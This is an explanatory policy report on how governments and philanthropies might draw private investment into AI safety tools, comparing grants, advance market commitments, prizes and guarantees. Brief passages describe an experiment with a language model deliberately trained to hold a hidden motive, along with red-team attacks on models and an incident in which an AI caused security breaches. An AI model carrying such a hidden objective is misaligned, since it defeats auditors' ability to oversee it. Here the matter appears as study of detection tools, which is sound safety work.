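# Financing mechanisms to pull private investment into AI safety tools

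## AI safety tools, who buys them, and the schemes for funding them

AI safety tools are products and services that evaluate AI models, explain their internal workings, or protect models and the systems they interact with. AI developers build many of these tools for their own use. Specialist firms and research groups supply others, and governments run some of their own. These tools also benefit people who don't buy them, so some policy researchers want governments or philanthropies to attract private investment. These funders could promise to buy tools that do not exist yet, offer prizes for them, or cover part of investors' losses. Others think ordinary customers, regulation or research grants will be enough.

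### Three kinds of tool

Evaluation means testing what a model can do or how it behaves. One widely used example is the Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity group SecureBio. Its 322 questions cover practical laboratory problems, such as why an experiment went wrong, and focus on methods that could be used for either medicine or weapons. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 expert virologists helped to develop it. In April 2026 SecureBio had one week of access to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and ran the test on it. The model scored 52%, higher than every human expert who had answered questions from the test. A developer that sees such a score can no longer assume the model lacks this expertise and has to rely on its safeguards.

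Interpretability research tries to explain a model's behaviour from the inside. Between reading text and producing it, a language model works with long lists of numbers, called activations, which people cannot read directly. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a way to translate them into English. The developer trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description presumably contains some of the activation's information. Anthropic tested this on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motive, visible only in odd habits like putting chocolate into every recipe. An auditor using this method, without access to the training data, found the motive in only 12 to 15% of attempts, compared with under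 3% with other interpretability tools. This was a toy problem, and the descriptions sometimes contain invented details.

Security work includes repairing software and preventing the theft of AI models. Codex Security, an agent that OpenAI launched in March 2026, does the first and already has users. It reads a program's code, works out what an attacker might target, tests suspected flaws by attacking them in an isolated environment, and proposes repairs. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* reported 792 critical findings from a month of scanning 1.2 million code changes. Preventing theft means protecting a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes protecting weights with dedicated hardware modules, which have not yet been built. Such a module would be simpler than a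 general-purpose AI chip, which might make it easier to verify mathematically.

### Who buys them

AI developers are the main customers for evaluation and also its main suppliers. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about new models, and found that 68% were the developers' own work. There are few outside testers, and developers often use the same ones. Holmes reported in *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all hired Irregular, a start-up that checks how people might use models for cyberattacks or fraud. Irregular's *Introducing Frontier AI Security* gives the firm's annual revenue only as "millions" and names the UK government as a partner.

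Governments also create customers by law. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes. Because the auditor checks compliance with the statute, the law guarantees work for auditors but does less to guarantee customers for anyone who invents a better test.

Companies that deploy AI spend most readily on security. Axios' *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to automate code security reviews* (2026) describes a growing market in which AI labs compete with each other and with older security vendors. Google offers its own code-repair agent to business customers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. Independent evaluation has not caught on to the same extent. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, which draws on conversations with firms in several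 sectors, found capable organisations managing their AI systems largely from scratch, without shared standards.

Insurers are possible buyers of AI safety tools, though not yet established ones. They have to tell careful clients from careless ones, which gives them a reason to pay for evaluations. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists Munich Re, Chubb and several start-ups that sell cover for AI failures, including Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company. But the policies on sale in 2025 covered only small and medium accidents.

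Interpretability tools have the fewest customers. Anthropic built its method for its own use and audited its own models with it before release. The Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommends that US agencies become early buyers, because companies may neglect research that brings no immediate commercial return.

### Why a market may supply too few of them

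A market can be thin without failing, since customers may simply not want the product. The case for subsidizing AI safety tools therefore depends on whether there is reason to think they are worth more to society than buyers will pay. The Center for Global Development (CGD) gives four such reasons for innovation in general, in an appeal for donors to fund schemes that its own researchers helped to design. One of them, political pressure to hold prices down in a crisis, has had little relevance to AI tools so far. The other three also apply to AI tools, and AI adds another because developers do not pay the full cost of the harm their models do.

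The virology test also benefits people who do not buy it. SecureBio publishes all its scores on a public dashboard that covers models from nine companies. A health ministry or a rival developer can look up how dangerous a model's knowledge has become for free, and so can the public, which has the most to lose from an engineered epidemic. SecureBio could keep the scores secret and charge for them, but a warning does less good when few people see it, so benefiting non-buyers is much of the product's purpose. CGD illustrates this kind of spillover with COVID-19 vaccine capacity, which was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world when buyers paid $6 to $40. The same mechanism applies to a virology test, but the gap between value and price cannot be inferred from the vaccine figures, because the test's value depends on the chance of an epidemic that has not happened. *The Benchmark Ceiling*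 (2026) concludes that governments should pay for advanced evaluations as they pay for measurement standards.

Software repair also benefits people who don't pay for it. Woeste reports in *Hack to the Future* that FuzzingBrain, a repair system that grew out of a US government contest, has found 62 flaws in 26 open-source projects, and maintainers have patched 36 of them. Everyone who runs those programs gets a safer copy, but open-source projects have notoriously little money to pay for the work.

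Copying is a separate problem. Anthropic released the training code for its method of reading activations so that anyone could build on it, which it can afford to do because it makes its money selling access to Claude. If a start-up had only the method to sell, competitors could reproduce it without paying for the research. Trout points out that spillovers are more common for intangible assets such as algorithms than for other assets, and that exploratory safety research combines them with large upfront costs. He expects firms to do too little of it. He makes an exception for steady refinement of known techniques, much of which improves the product as well as its safety and which developers fund willingly. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) goes further and calls for treating interpretability as public infrastructure, with direct support for open-source work.

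Evaluators also have few potential buyers. Only a handful of companies develop the most advanced models, and an evaluator that specialises in those models has no one else to sell to. This creates a risk that economists call hold-up. Once a supplier has sunk its investment, buyers can force the price down, and a supplier that foresees this may never invest. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a virology test costs $2 million to write and $50,000 to run on each model. Once the evaluator has spent the $2 million, it is better off accepting any fee above $50,000 than refusing it. At a fee of $100,000 it would need 40 sales to recover its costs, from perhaps five customers. Even those few may not each buy the test separately, because developers already share the real virology test through the Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, according to a system card quoted in TakeOverBench's *Biological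 weapons development*.

The available evidence of buyers' power concerns contract terms and working conditions more than prices. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that developers often undertake outside assessments voluntarily and usually give assessors limited access and only days to work. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, worry that evaluators who are unsure of their legal liability may feel pressure to sign exploitative contracts. Depending on developers for income can also bias evaluators' results. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, compare small evaluators' position to that of Arthur Andersen,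 which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. But evaluators may have some power too. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all used Irregular for cybersecurity tests, and a tester that several developers rely on is not easy to replace.

Protection of model weights illustrates the last failure. Developers have strong incentives to guard their weights, as Nevo acknowledges in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, but a thief who strips the safeguards from a stolen model and passes it on can harm many people who have no dealings with the developer. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, adds that the public may never learn of a theft, in which case the company suffers no direct consequences, while tight security slows its research and product releases from the first day. A developer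 that weighs only its own losses will therefore buy less protection than society as a whole would want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes the same argument more generally, saying that companies have less reason to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Trout thinks competition already does a good deal to prevent frequent accidents that annoy customers, and sees neglect mainly in rare catastrophes. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to have higher priority, though it does not measure how much research would be enough.

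Codex Security is least affected by these problems because it makes the customer's own code safer, OpenAI's models are hard to copy, and any company that writes software is a potential buyer. A funding scheme that made sense for interpretability could be a waste of money for Codex Security.

### Push funding, pull funding and shared losses

Push funding pays for effort before anyone knows the result, as a research grant does. With pull funding, a funder promises money in advance and pays only for a verified result. CGD recommends pull funding where the funder knows what it needs but cannot tell who is best placed to supply it. Push funding suits the earlier stage, when researchers are still finding out what is possible.

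The two main pull schemes are advance market commitments (AMCs) and inducement prizes. An AMC is a binding promise to buy a future product that meets a set specification, or to top up its price. The promise applies to any qualifying supplier. Five governments and the Gates Foundation made such a promise for pneumococcal vaccines in 2009. An inducement prize is a fixed reward, announced in advance, for whoever meets a stated goal.

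Two further schemes reduce the investor's losses instead of supporting the supplier's income. A guarantee is a promise to repay investors part of what they lose. Blended finance combines ordinary commercial investment with money from funders who accept low returns or high risk, in a single fund or deal. It often relies on first-loss capital, which is public or philanthropic money that absorbs losses before private investors lose anything.

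| Scheme | Who pays | When | For what | Who bears the risk of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advance market commitment | Governments, philanthropies or companies | After a qualifying tool exists, as users take it up | Each purchase, or a top-up on its price | Suppliers and their investors |
| Inducement prize | A sponsor | Once, when judges confirm success | Reaching the stated goal | Contestants, including all the losers |
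| Guarantee | A public body or foundation | After an investment has lost money | An agreed part of the loss | The guarantor and the investors together |
| Blended finance with first-loss capital | Public or philanthropic investors, beside commercial ones | At the start | A stake in a fund or company | First-loss capital up to its limit, then commercial investors |

A hypothetical tool costs $10 million to develop, has a 30% chance of working, and would earn $20 million if it worked. Its expected revenue is $6 million, which is $4 million less than its cost, so investors who judge by expected return stay away. A $4 million grant would close the gap, and the funder would pay it whether or not the tool worked. An AMC would need to add about $13.3 million to the revenue, which the funder would pay only if the tool worked. A guarantee would need to repay about $5.7 million of the loss, which the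 funder would pay only if the tool failed.

Each scheme costs the funder $4 million on average, but only if everybody agrees on a 30% chance of success. A funder that privately puts the chance at 10% will expect to pay $1.3 million for its AMC and over $5 million for its guarantee. The incentives also differ, because a supplier that fails gets nothing under an AMC, while a generous guarantee reduces the loss from failure. A prize of $13.3 million has the same payout and expected cost as the AMC, except that the winner is paid even if nobody uses the tool.

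### Four questions that divide the views

The example assumes that someone can tell whether the tool works. One question is therefore whether the funder can write a specification, meaning the conditions a tool must meet before the funder pays, and check that the tool meets them. It is easy to require 300 questions written by virologists, but much harder to require that the scores predict real danger. For interpretability, the FAS memo concedes that even starting work on standard metrics may be premature.

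Another question is whether demand will last, since advance market commitments (AMCs) and prizes both run out. Investors who hope to build a company care about follow-on demand, meaning purchases that continue after the subsidy ends. For most evaluation tools, those purchases would have to come from the same few developers.

People also disagree about whether the private money is additional, meaning that it would not have been invested without the scheme. Fund managers more readily report a leverage ratio, which counts private money per public or philanthropic dollar whether or not the scheme caused the investment. If a public fund puts $10 million into a security start-up alongside $40 million from venture capitalists, the ratio is four to one. But if the venture capitalists would have invested their $40 million anyway, as they already do in some safety companies, none of it is additional.

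Finally, suppliers have to believe that the funder will pay several years from now, and they have to deliver the tool while it is still useful. The timing is unusually difficult in AI. For example, a funder that promised in 2024 to buy a test showing when a model overtakes human virologists would have wanted it well before April 2026, when GPT-5.5 outscored every expert on SecureBio's list.

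## The case that the market will supply these tools without help

Investors put $6.34 billion into AI security start-ups in 2025, almost three times as much as in 2024, according to Software Strategies Blog. People who expect the market to supply AI safety tools on its own can cite this growth. Companies need to test, monitor and secure AI before they can trust it with important work, and every public failure brings the toolmakers more customers. On this view, a government that offers prizes or guarantees will mostly pay investors to do what they would have done anyway.

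### Why customers would pay

Much of the evidence for this demand comes from companies that profit from it. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would buy Promptfoo, which tests AI applications for security flaws, it called evaluation, security and compliance "foundational requirements" for businesses that use AI agents. It also said that over a quarter of the Fortune 500 already relied on Promptfoo's tools. *10 Cool Companies That Raised Funding In September 2026* (Whiting, 2026) quotes the head of the data security company Cyera, who says large companies report that they must trust what agents can see and do before they use more of them.

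*AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives a formula for what this trust is worth. An AI project's value to a company, adjusted for risk, is E(X) − λσ(X), where E(X) is the expected return, σ(X) is the standard deviation (how widely the possible returns spread), and λ is how strongly the company dislikes uncertainty. In an invented example, a customer-service agent with an expected return of $10 million and a standard deviation of $6 million is worth $7 million to a company whose λ is 0.5. A testing tool that cuts the standard deviation to $2 million raises that value to $9 million, so the company should be willing to pay up to $2 million for the tool.

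E(X) covers only the company's own returns. Harm to anyone else counts only if it leads to a lawsuit, a fine or a lost customer, so this view relies on liability as well as adoption. Tomei and colleagues note that some AI vendors have promised customers unlimited compensation to keep up their sales, which gives those vendors good reason to prevent accidents. Investors are also backing insurance. According to Insurance Journal (2025), AIUC, Trout's employer, raised $15 million in 2025 to sell cover that costs less for AI agents that do well in its audits.

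Incidents can create demand quickly. In summer 2026, OpenAI's AI caused security breaches inside and outside the company, and its staff scrambled to understand why. Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, a start-up that studies how models work internally. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* puts the possible acquisition price at four or more times investors' February valuation of Goodfire.

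If customers and investors respond like this, a subsidy gives public money to start-ups that could have raised private money, and it may draw engineers away from what customers want and towards the funder's specification. A funder is also likely to learn about a new kind of attack later than a bank that has just suffered one. Tomei and colleagues do not go this far. They want market mechanisms to work alongside regulation, do not think market forces alone can protect the public, and count subsidies among the ways to build such a market.

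### What investors are buying

The growth began well before the incidents of 2026. Software Strategies Blog counted $274 million in eight deals in the first quarter of 2024 and $2.17 billion in 28 deals in the last quarter of 2025. This is one blogger's analysis of Crunchbase data and covers only Series A to C, the rounds that usually follow a start-up's initial seed funding. The sums are small beside the investment in AI itself. S&P Global (2026) reported that generative AI companies raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, about double the total for 2025. On these figures, AI security raised roughly six cents in 2025 for every dollar that went to generative AI, though the two counts use different definitions.

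"AI security" is also a loose label. Software Strategies Blog's *$3.6 Billion in Crunchbase funding, $96 Billion in M&A* (2026) lists ten start-ups that had raised a total of $3.6 billion by March 2026. About three quarters went to Cyera, which protects company data, and Saviynt, which manages who has access to what. Another $555 million went to Torq, 7AI and Dropzone AI, which use AI agents to do the ordinary work of a security team. Going by the blog's descriptions, four of the ten mainly sell ways to secure or govern AI systems, and these four had raised about $240 million, or 7% of the total.

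Securing AI is a much larger part of the business among the youngest companies. *AI security took more than one in three cybersecurity seed funding deals* (Zorz, 2026) covers US deals in the third quarter of 2026 and counts companies that use AI for security work separately. Most of the AI security start-ups were building ways to secure agents. Larger funding rounds also went to companies that secure agents. Zenity monitors companies' agents while they work (Dina, 2026, *Zenity raises $125m to secure AI agents, not models*). HiddenLayer will spend part of its new money on similar protection for coding agents (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Straiker finds, tests and protects agents (Dina, 2026, *Straiker raises $64M to secure enterprise AI agents*).

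| Company | Money raised | What it sells | Main buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyera | $1.4 billion during 2026 | Protection of company data | Large companies |
| Zenity | $125 million, August 2026 | Monitoring of agents at work | Companies that use agents |
| HiddenLayer | $100 million, September 2026 | Protection of AI systems in use | Companies that use AI |
| Straiker | $64 million, June 2026 | Testing and protection of agents | Companies that use agents |
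| Alice | $140 million, August 2026 | Attacks on models to find weaknesses | AI developers and companies that use AI |
| Goodfire | $150 million, February 2026 | Interpretability for designing models and for science | Companies and research institutes |
| AIUC | $15 million, July 2025 | Audits and insurance for agents | Sellers and users of agents |

Alice is the best counterexample to the worry that evaluators have too few customers. The company, formerly ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing the worst material on the internet. *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship* (Dina, 2026) reports that it now uses that knowledge to attack models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere before release. Other businesses use Alice to run simulated attacks on AI they have already deployed, looking for data leaks and breaches of their own rules. Alice can therefore spread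 the cost of its research over many buyers. Press estimates of its value range from $700 million to nearly $1 billion. An evaluator of biological risks would find it harder to attract such a wide range of buyers, because businesses such as banks have little use for a 322-question virology test.

Goodfire is a less clear case. It raised $50 million in 2025 from investors that included Anthropic, according to its *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research*, and then $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes two main uses for its platform. The first is shaping and monitoring models, and the company says it halved the rate at which a language model made things up. The second is extracting scientific knowledge from models, and the company reports finding a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's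 disease. Customers who pay for better products and discoveries also pay for techniques that could help an auditor find a model's hidden objective. But they have no particular reason to pay for the audit, and Goodfire does not list independent audits as a main use.

Evaluators of severe risks may also struggle to raise the larger funding rounds. Zorz reports that a start-up now needs about $3 million in annual recurring revenue for a strong Series A, up from about $1 million a few years ago. The hypothetical virology evaluator described earlier charges $100,000 a test, so it would need to sell 30 tests a year to perhaps five developers. A company that sells agent monitoring could seek the same revenue from thousands of potential customers.

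The table has no row for the protection of model weights. This is weak evidence of a gap, because the table lists only some prominent rounds and would miss anything developers build for themselves.

### Start-ups that sell themselves

Investors can also make money when a larger company buys the start-up, even if it never had many customers. Promptfoo had raised about $22 million and was valued at about $119 million when OpenAI agreed to buy it, according to CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition*. Security companies are buying start-ups too. Cyera agreed to pay $1 billion for Oasis Security in July 2026, and two days later the identity company Okta announced that it would acquire Permiso. Zorz describes both deals as purchases of agent security. Software Strategies Blog also lists Palo Alto Networks' purchase of Protect AI, for around $500 million, and Check Point's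 purchase of Lakera.

Headline totals overstate this activity. The $96 billion that the blog reports for 2025 covers all cybersecurity acquisitions. Of the 426 cybersecurity deals SecurityWeek tracked that year, only 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

The prospect of a sale encourages investors to back start-ups, which supports the case against subsidy, but a sale can also remove an independent supplier. OpenAI plans to build Promptfoo's tests into Frontier, its platform for business agents, while keeping an open-source version available. This may help businesses that want to test their own agents. But an evaluator owned by OpenAI cannot give an independent opinion of OpenAI's models, and rival developers would be reluctant to show it their unreleased models.

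### Forecasts of the market's size

Forecasts project enormous growth, but they measure different things. Software Strategies Blog cites two forecasts from the research firm Gartner for 2024 to 2029. One projects that spending on "AI cybersecurity" will rise about sixteenfold, from $10.8 billion to $172 billion. The other projects spending on "AI-amplified security" slightly more than tripling, from $49 billion to $160 billion. Tomei and colleagues cite a third forecast, of $276 billion by 2030, for reducing the risks of AI.

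These numbers might still help an investor decide whether to fund a company like Zenity, but they are much less useful for deciding on a subsidy. They include spending that doesn't make any AI model safer, such as when a business buys an AI system to sort its security alerts. Even an accurate forecast of spending on safety tools would not show whether that spending was enough, since that depends on harms to people who are not customers.

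### A model of when profit leads to safety

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how much safety companies would choose if they cared only about profit. One provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. In Tsoy's example the firms are travel agencies with a chatbot, which might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies bear the cost of such accidents through fines and lost reputation, and the provider bears none directly. The game has four steps:

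1. The provider decides how much safety training to do, which benefits every firm.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and prices follow from consumer demand.

A firm's cost per unit of output, before any access fee, is a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β, where k is the firm's own safety training and n is the provider's, both measured in data points. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits each firm's work less well than the firm's own. The fraction is the accident cost that more training can reduce, β determines how quickly it falls, and a is all other costs. A firm adds data until one more data point would cost more than it saves. This gives it a target level of safety, and it adds enough of its own data to the provider's to reach it.

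Competition pushes each firm's safety target above the level that would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and wins customers from its rivals, so much of its gain is their loss. With five firms whose products are close substitutes (0.8 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that a fall in one firm's costs raises its own profit about 3.7 times as much as it raises the industry's. Each firm then aims for roughly 1.9 times the safety that would be best for the industry as a whole. But adding rivals does not always raise the target, because each new firm takes sales from the others, and a firm with fewer sales saves less by preventing accidents.

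The provider may invest too little in safety training because it pays for the training first and negotiates with the firms afterwards, so they keep part of the benefit. This is hold-up again, with the AI developer as the supplier. With subscription fees and equal bargaining power, the provider receives half of the gain from its own safety training. If ρ is 0.5, it does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry, assuming the firms would add some of their own in either case. The firms would be willing to pay for more if they acted together, but each bargains alone.

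Tsoy's results give opponents of subsidy a good argument that the money could be wasted. If the firms already add to the provider's training, a modest subsidy to the provider leads the firms to do less. The industry may save money, since one round of training serves everyone, but customers are no safer. A subsidy to the firms would make customers safer. If the provider already does so much that the firms add nothing, however, the subsidy has to go to the provider. A funder therefore needs to know who is investing before deciding whom to pay.

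The model excludes catastrophic risks. It covers smaller errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, which become steadily rarer with more training and whose costs reach the firms that caused them. Neither condition holds for an engineered epidemic. Tsoy's main benchmarks also leave out direct harm to consumers, so a firm can exceed the safety level that is best for its industry and still fall short of what the public needs. The model includes no independent toolmakers, so it doesn't show whether a firm would spend any of its safety budget on outside evaluations or all of it on more training data.

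### What AI companies chose to research

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers by topic and asked whether each topic would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

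The largest group, 39% of the papers, dealt with better ways to train models on human feedback. This fits the market view, because the same training makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to embarrass its owner. Interpretability came second with 24%, although it had few outside customers, and safety evaluations made up 11%. The companies had published nothing on the safety of several AI systems interacting, and only one paper that deliberately created a deceptive model, or something similar, to test safety methods on it. Delaney and colleagues expected both topics to stay neglected without outside support. They expected the same for designs that are safe from the start, such as those whose behavior developers can prove in advance.

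This record is now out of date, and it was always incomplete. A company may keep its best safety work secret, and 19 papers on interpretability do not amount to a tool that an auditor can use. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Nanda, Engels and colleagues, described in December 2025 how Google DeepMind's interpretability team had since moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards problems where it could measure progress. That shift may produce usable tools sooner, but it leaves more of the ambitious work to others.

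### Which tools look undersupplied

- Security and monitoring for companies that use AI agents do not look undersupplied. The evidence is strong, since customers, investors and acquirers are all spending money on them. Whether the products work well is another matter.
- Testing for everyday failures, such as data leaks and offensive replies, also seems to have a healthy market. The evidence is fairly good, though much of it comes from sellers. Tsoy's model gives a reason to expect it where competition is strong and accidents hurt the firms responsible.
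- Evaluation of severe risks is probably undersupplied. The evidence is moderate: there are few buyers and large benefits to everyone else, but nobody has measured the shortfall. Alice's work for AI developers shows that some demand exists for testing models before release.
- Interpretability for checking whether a model is safe may be undersupplied. The evidence is weak and mixed, because Goodfire has raised plenty of money but mainly sells other uses of the same techniques.
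- Protection of model weights could be undersupplied, but the case rests on developers' incentives. Investment figures do little to test it because developers can do the work themselves.
- Repair of open-source software looks undersupplied, with moderate evidence. Many of the flaws that FuzzingBrain found were still waiting for a patch when Woeste reported on it.
- Tools for keeping groups of interacting AI agents safe looked neglected in 2024. The evidence is weak by now, because it rests on a count of papers that ended before most of the investment in agent security.

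## The case for promising to buy: advance market commitments

An advance market commitment (AMC) protects suppliers from hold-up, in which buyers force down the price after a supplier has invested. Hold-up is a particular danger for an evaluator of severe risks because it has perhaps five possible customers. Economists developed AMCs for vaccines, and most of the evidence about them still comes from one vaccine programme.

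### How the promise works

Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed advance market commitments in 2004 for diseases like malaria, whose victims mostly live in countries that cannot pay much for vaccines. Donors would promise to top up the price of any new vaccine that met a technical standard. To qualify, the manufacturer would have to cap its own price near the cost of making one more dose.

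The top-up rewards research, and the price cap keeps the vaccine affordable. If a company recovers its research costs through a high price, it shuts out people who could have paid what a dose costs to make but can't pay the research costs added to it. Under an AMC, donors pay for the research separately, and only as people take up the vaccine.

The promise has to come before the investment. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) model a donor bargaining with a supplier that has already invested, and they explain the AMC as a solution to this hold-up problem. Suppose (again with invented figures) that a tool costs $8 million to develop and almost nothing to run, and is worth $12 million to its buyers. If the two sides split the $12 million equally once the tool exists, the supplier gets $6 million and loses $2 million. A binding promise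 of a little over $2 million, on top of whatever the buyers pay, would make the investment worthwhile. A vague assurance would not be enough, because the donor could bargain as hard as everyone else once the tool was ready.

### What an investor would need

Now add the risk of failure. A start-up wants to build a tool that finds hidden motives in AI models. The tool would cost $20 million, has a 25% chance of working, and would earn $30 million from ordinary customers if it worked. If S is the promised subsidy in millions of dollars, investors break even on average when

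0.25 × (30 + S) = 20

which makes S $50 million, at an average cost to the funder of $12.5 million.

Waiting makes the promise much more expensive. Suppose investors put in the $20 million at the start, all the revenue arrives three years later, and they want an average return of 20% a year after allowing for failures. Their $20 million then has to grow to 20 × 1.2³, or $34.56 million:

0.25 × (30 + S) = 34.56

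The subsidy must now be about $108 million. The funder's average cost has more than doubled to $27 million, although the tool and its chance of success are the same.

A grant would be cheaper if the funder knew whom to back. With these figures, a grant of $15.7 million at the start would satisfy the same investors. For a government that borrows at 4%, the AMC's average payment of $27 million in three years is equivalent to about $24 million today. The AMC costs more because investors who want 20% a year have to fund the work until the payment arrives. But if the funder cannot tell the start-up from an equally confident rival that has no real chance, grants to both would cost over $31 million, which is more than the AMC. The case for an AMC is therefore stronger when the funder knows less about who can build the tool.

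### Why a payment per unit can fail

The simplest AMC would pay a fixed sum per dose until the fund ran out. This works badly with a single supplier. Snyder, Begor and Berndt, in *Economic Perspectives On The Advance Market Commitment For Pneumococcal Vaccines*, modelled a $1.5 billion fund that pays a $3.50 top-up on each dose, for a market needing 200 million doses a year. Each dose costs $3.50 to make and sells for the same amount, so the supplier profits only from the top-up. It must also spend $4 per dose of annual capacity it builds.

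A supplier that builds capacity for 200 million doses a year spends $800 million and collects the whole fund in just over two years. If it builds capacity for 55 million, it spends $220 million and collects the same amount in just under eight years. At the model's interest rate of 5%, the delay costs it about $180 million, far less than the $580 million it saves on capacity. A monopolist therefore chooses 55 million doses, and the donors spend all their money for about a quarter of the annual supply they wanted.

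The remedy is to cap each supplier's share of the fund at its share of the target. A company that commits to supply 15% of the target can earn at most 15% of the money. Each dose of annual capacity brings in $7.50 of subsidy and costs $4, so suppliers profit from adding capacity until supply reaches the target.

| Situation in Snyder and colleagues' model | Doses a year with the cap on subsidy | Doses a year without it |
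|---|---|---|
| One manufacturer | 200 million | 55 million |
| Two manufacturers | 200 million | 187 million |
| Three manufacturers | 200 million | 200 million |
| One manufacturer, which alone knows its production cost | 164 million | 85 million |
| The same, with a long-term price of $3.75 instead of $3.50 | 200 million | 114 million |
| One manufacturer, with an even chance of full demand or none | 0 | 37 million |

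Competition achieves much of what the cap does, because rivals race each other for the fund. But the cap makes things worse when demand is very uncertain. In the model, if there is an even chance that nobody wants the vaccine, each dose of capacity earns $3.75 on average, less than it costs, so the manufacturer builds nothing. With a small guarantee, under which donors buy 20% of the committed supply in the first year, 15% in the second and 10% in the third regardless of demand, the manufacturer again supplies all 200 million doses.

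Snyder and colleagues conclude from this that whoever has the most control over a risk should insure the others against it. A government that can require AI developers to use a test has far more control over demand for the test than its writers do.

The capacity problem carries over to only some AI safety tools. A company that sells interpretability software can serve every buyer at once, so it has little to gain from staying small. Audits that need scarce experts are more like vaccines. If only one auditor is qualified, it could keep a small staff and collect a per-audit subsidy slowly, so a funder would do better to pay it to commit to a certain number of audits each year.

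### Close and distant targets

The purpose of an AMC depends on how close the product is to being finished. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) distinguishes technologically close targets, which are nearly finished, from distant ones, which still need research. An AMC for a malaria vaccine that nobody yet knew how to make had to draw scientists into the search, while one for a vaccine in late clinical trials mainly has to get factories built.

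What the funder doesn't know also changes as a product nears completion. Researchers working on a distant target know more than the funder about whether their approach can succeed. Once trial results are public, the funder can judge that for itself, but the manufacturer now knows more about production costs and has a strong incentive to overstate them.

Distant targets are also harder to describe in advance, so a product may meet the written standard and still be something nobody wants. This is one reason to make buyers pay part of the price. They won't contribute to a product they don't want, so the donors keep their money.

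Another expert-written test like SecureBio's is a fairly close target for an AI safety tool, since people already know how to make one. A tool that reliably exposes a model's hidden motives is a distant target, because Anthropic's method of translating activations usually failed even on a toy problem.

Funders also have to decide how many winners to pay. Kremer and Glennerster wanted to concentrate the reward on one supplier, because a company that expects to share the money has less reason to start. In the investor's example without discounting, suppose two start-ups each have an independent 25% chance of success and would split both the customers and the subsidy if both succeeded. The promised subsidy then has to rise from $50 million to about $61 million, and the funder's average payment rises from $12.5 million to about $27 million. In exchange, the chance of getting at least one working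 tool rises from 25% to 44%.

Kremer and colleagues think AMCs for products far from completion may offer larger benefits overall, but they expect politics to favour products that are nearly ready. Companies with a nearly finished product lobby harder than those with only an idea, and politicians want a success before they leave office. The same companies may also lobby for a specification that fits their own product and excludes a rival's. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several AMCs together, some with quick results and some with ambitious targets.

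### The pneumococcal pilot

The pilot was originally meant for malaria. In 2003 the Center for Global Development convened a working group on AMCs, which turned to pneumococcal disease because a programme there could show results quickly. The World Health Organization estimated that the disease killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. Rich countries already had a vaccine against seven strains, and two companies were in the late stages of developing vaccines that also covered strains common in poor countries.

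In 2007 Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia, the United Kingdom and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. The programme opened in 2009 under Gavi, an alliance that pays for vaccines in poor countries, and covered 73 countries. Manufacturers competed for ten-year contracts that capped the price at $3.50 a dose. Gavi wanted 200 million doses a year, and each company's share of the fund matched the share of that target it agreed to supply.

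In 2010, GlaxoSmithKline and Pfizer each committed to supply 30 million doses a year, 15% of the target, so each could earn $225 million from the fund. The fund added $3.50 to the price of the early doses, raising it to $7. At 30 million doses a year, the $225 million would last a little over two years. After that, the companies had to keep supplying doses at no more than $3.50 until the contract ended. The poorest countries paid $0.20 of that price and Gavi paid the rest.

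The companies still took a risk, because they had to supply whatever Gavi ordered, up to the amount they had committed, but Gavi did not have to order that amount. UNICEF, which buys vaccines for Gavi, therefore made the three-year guarantee that Snyder and colleagues tested in their model.

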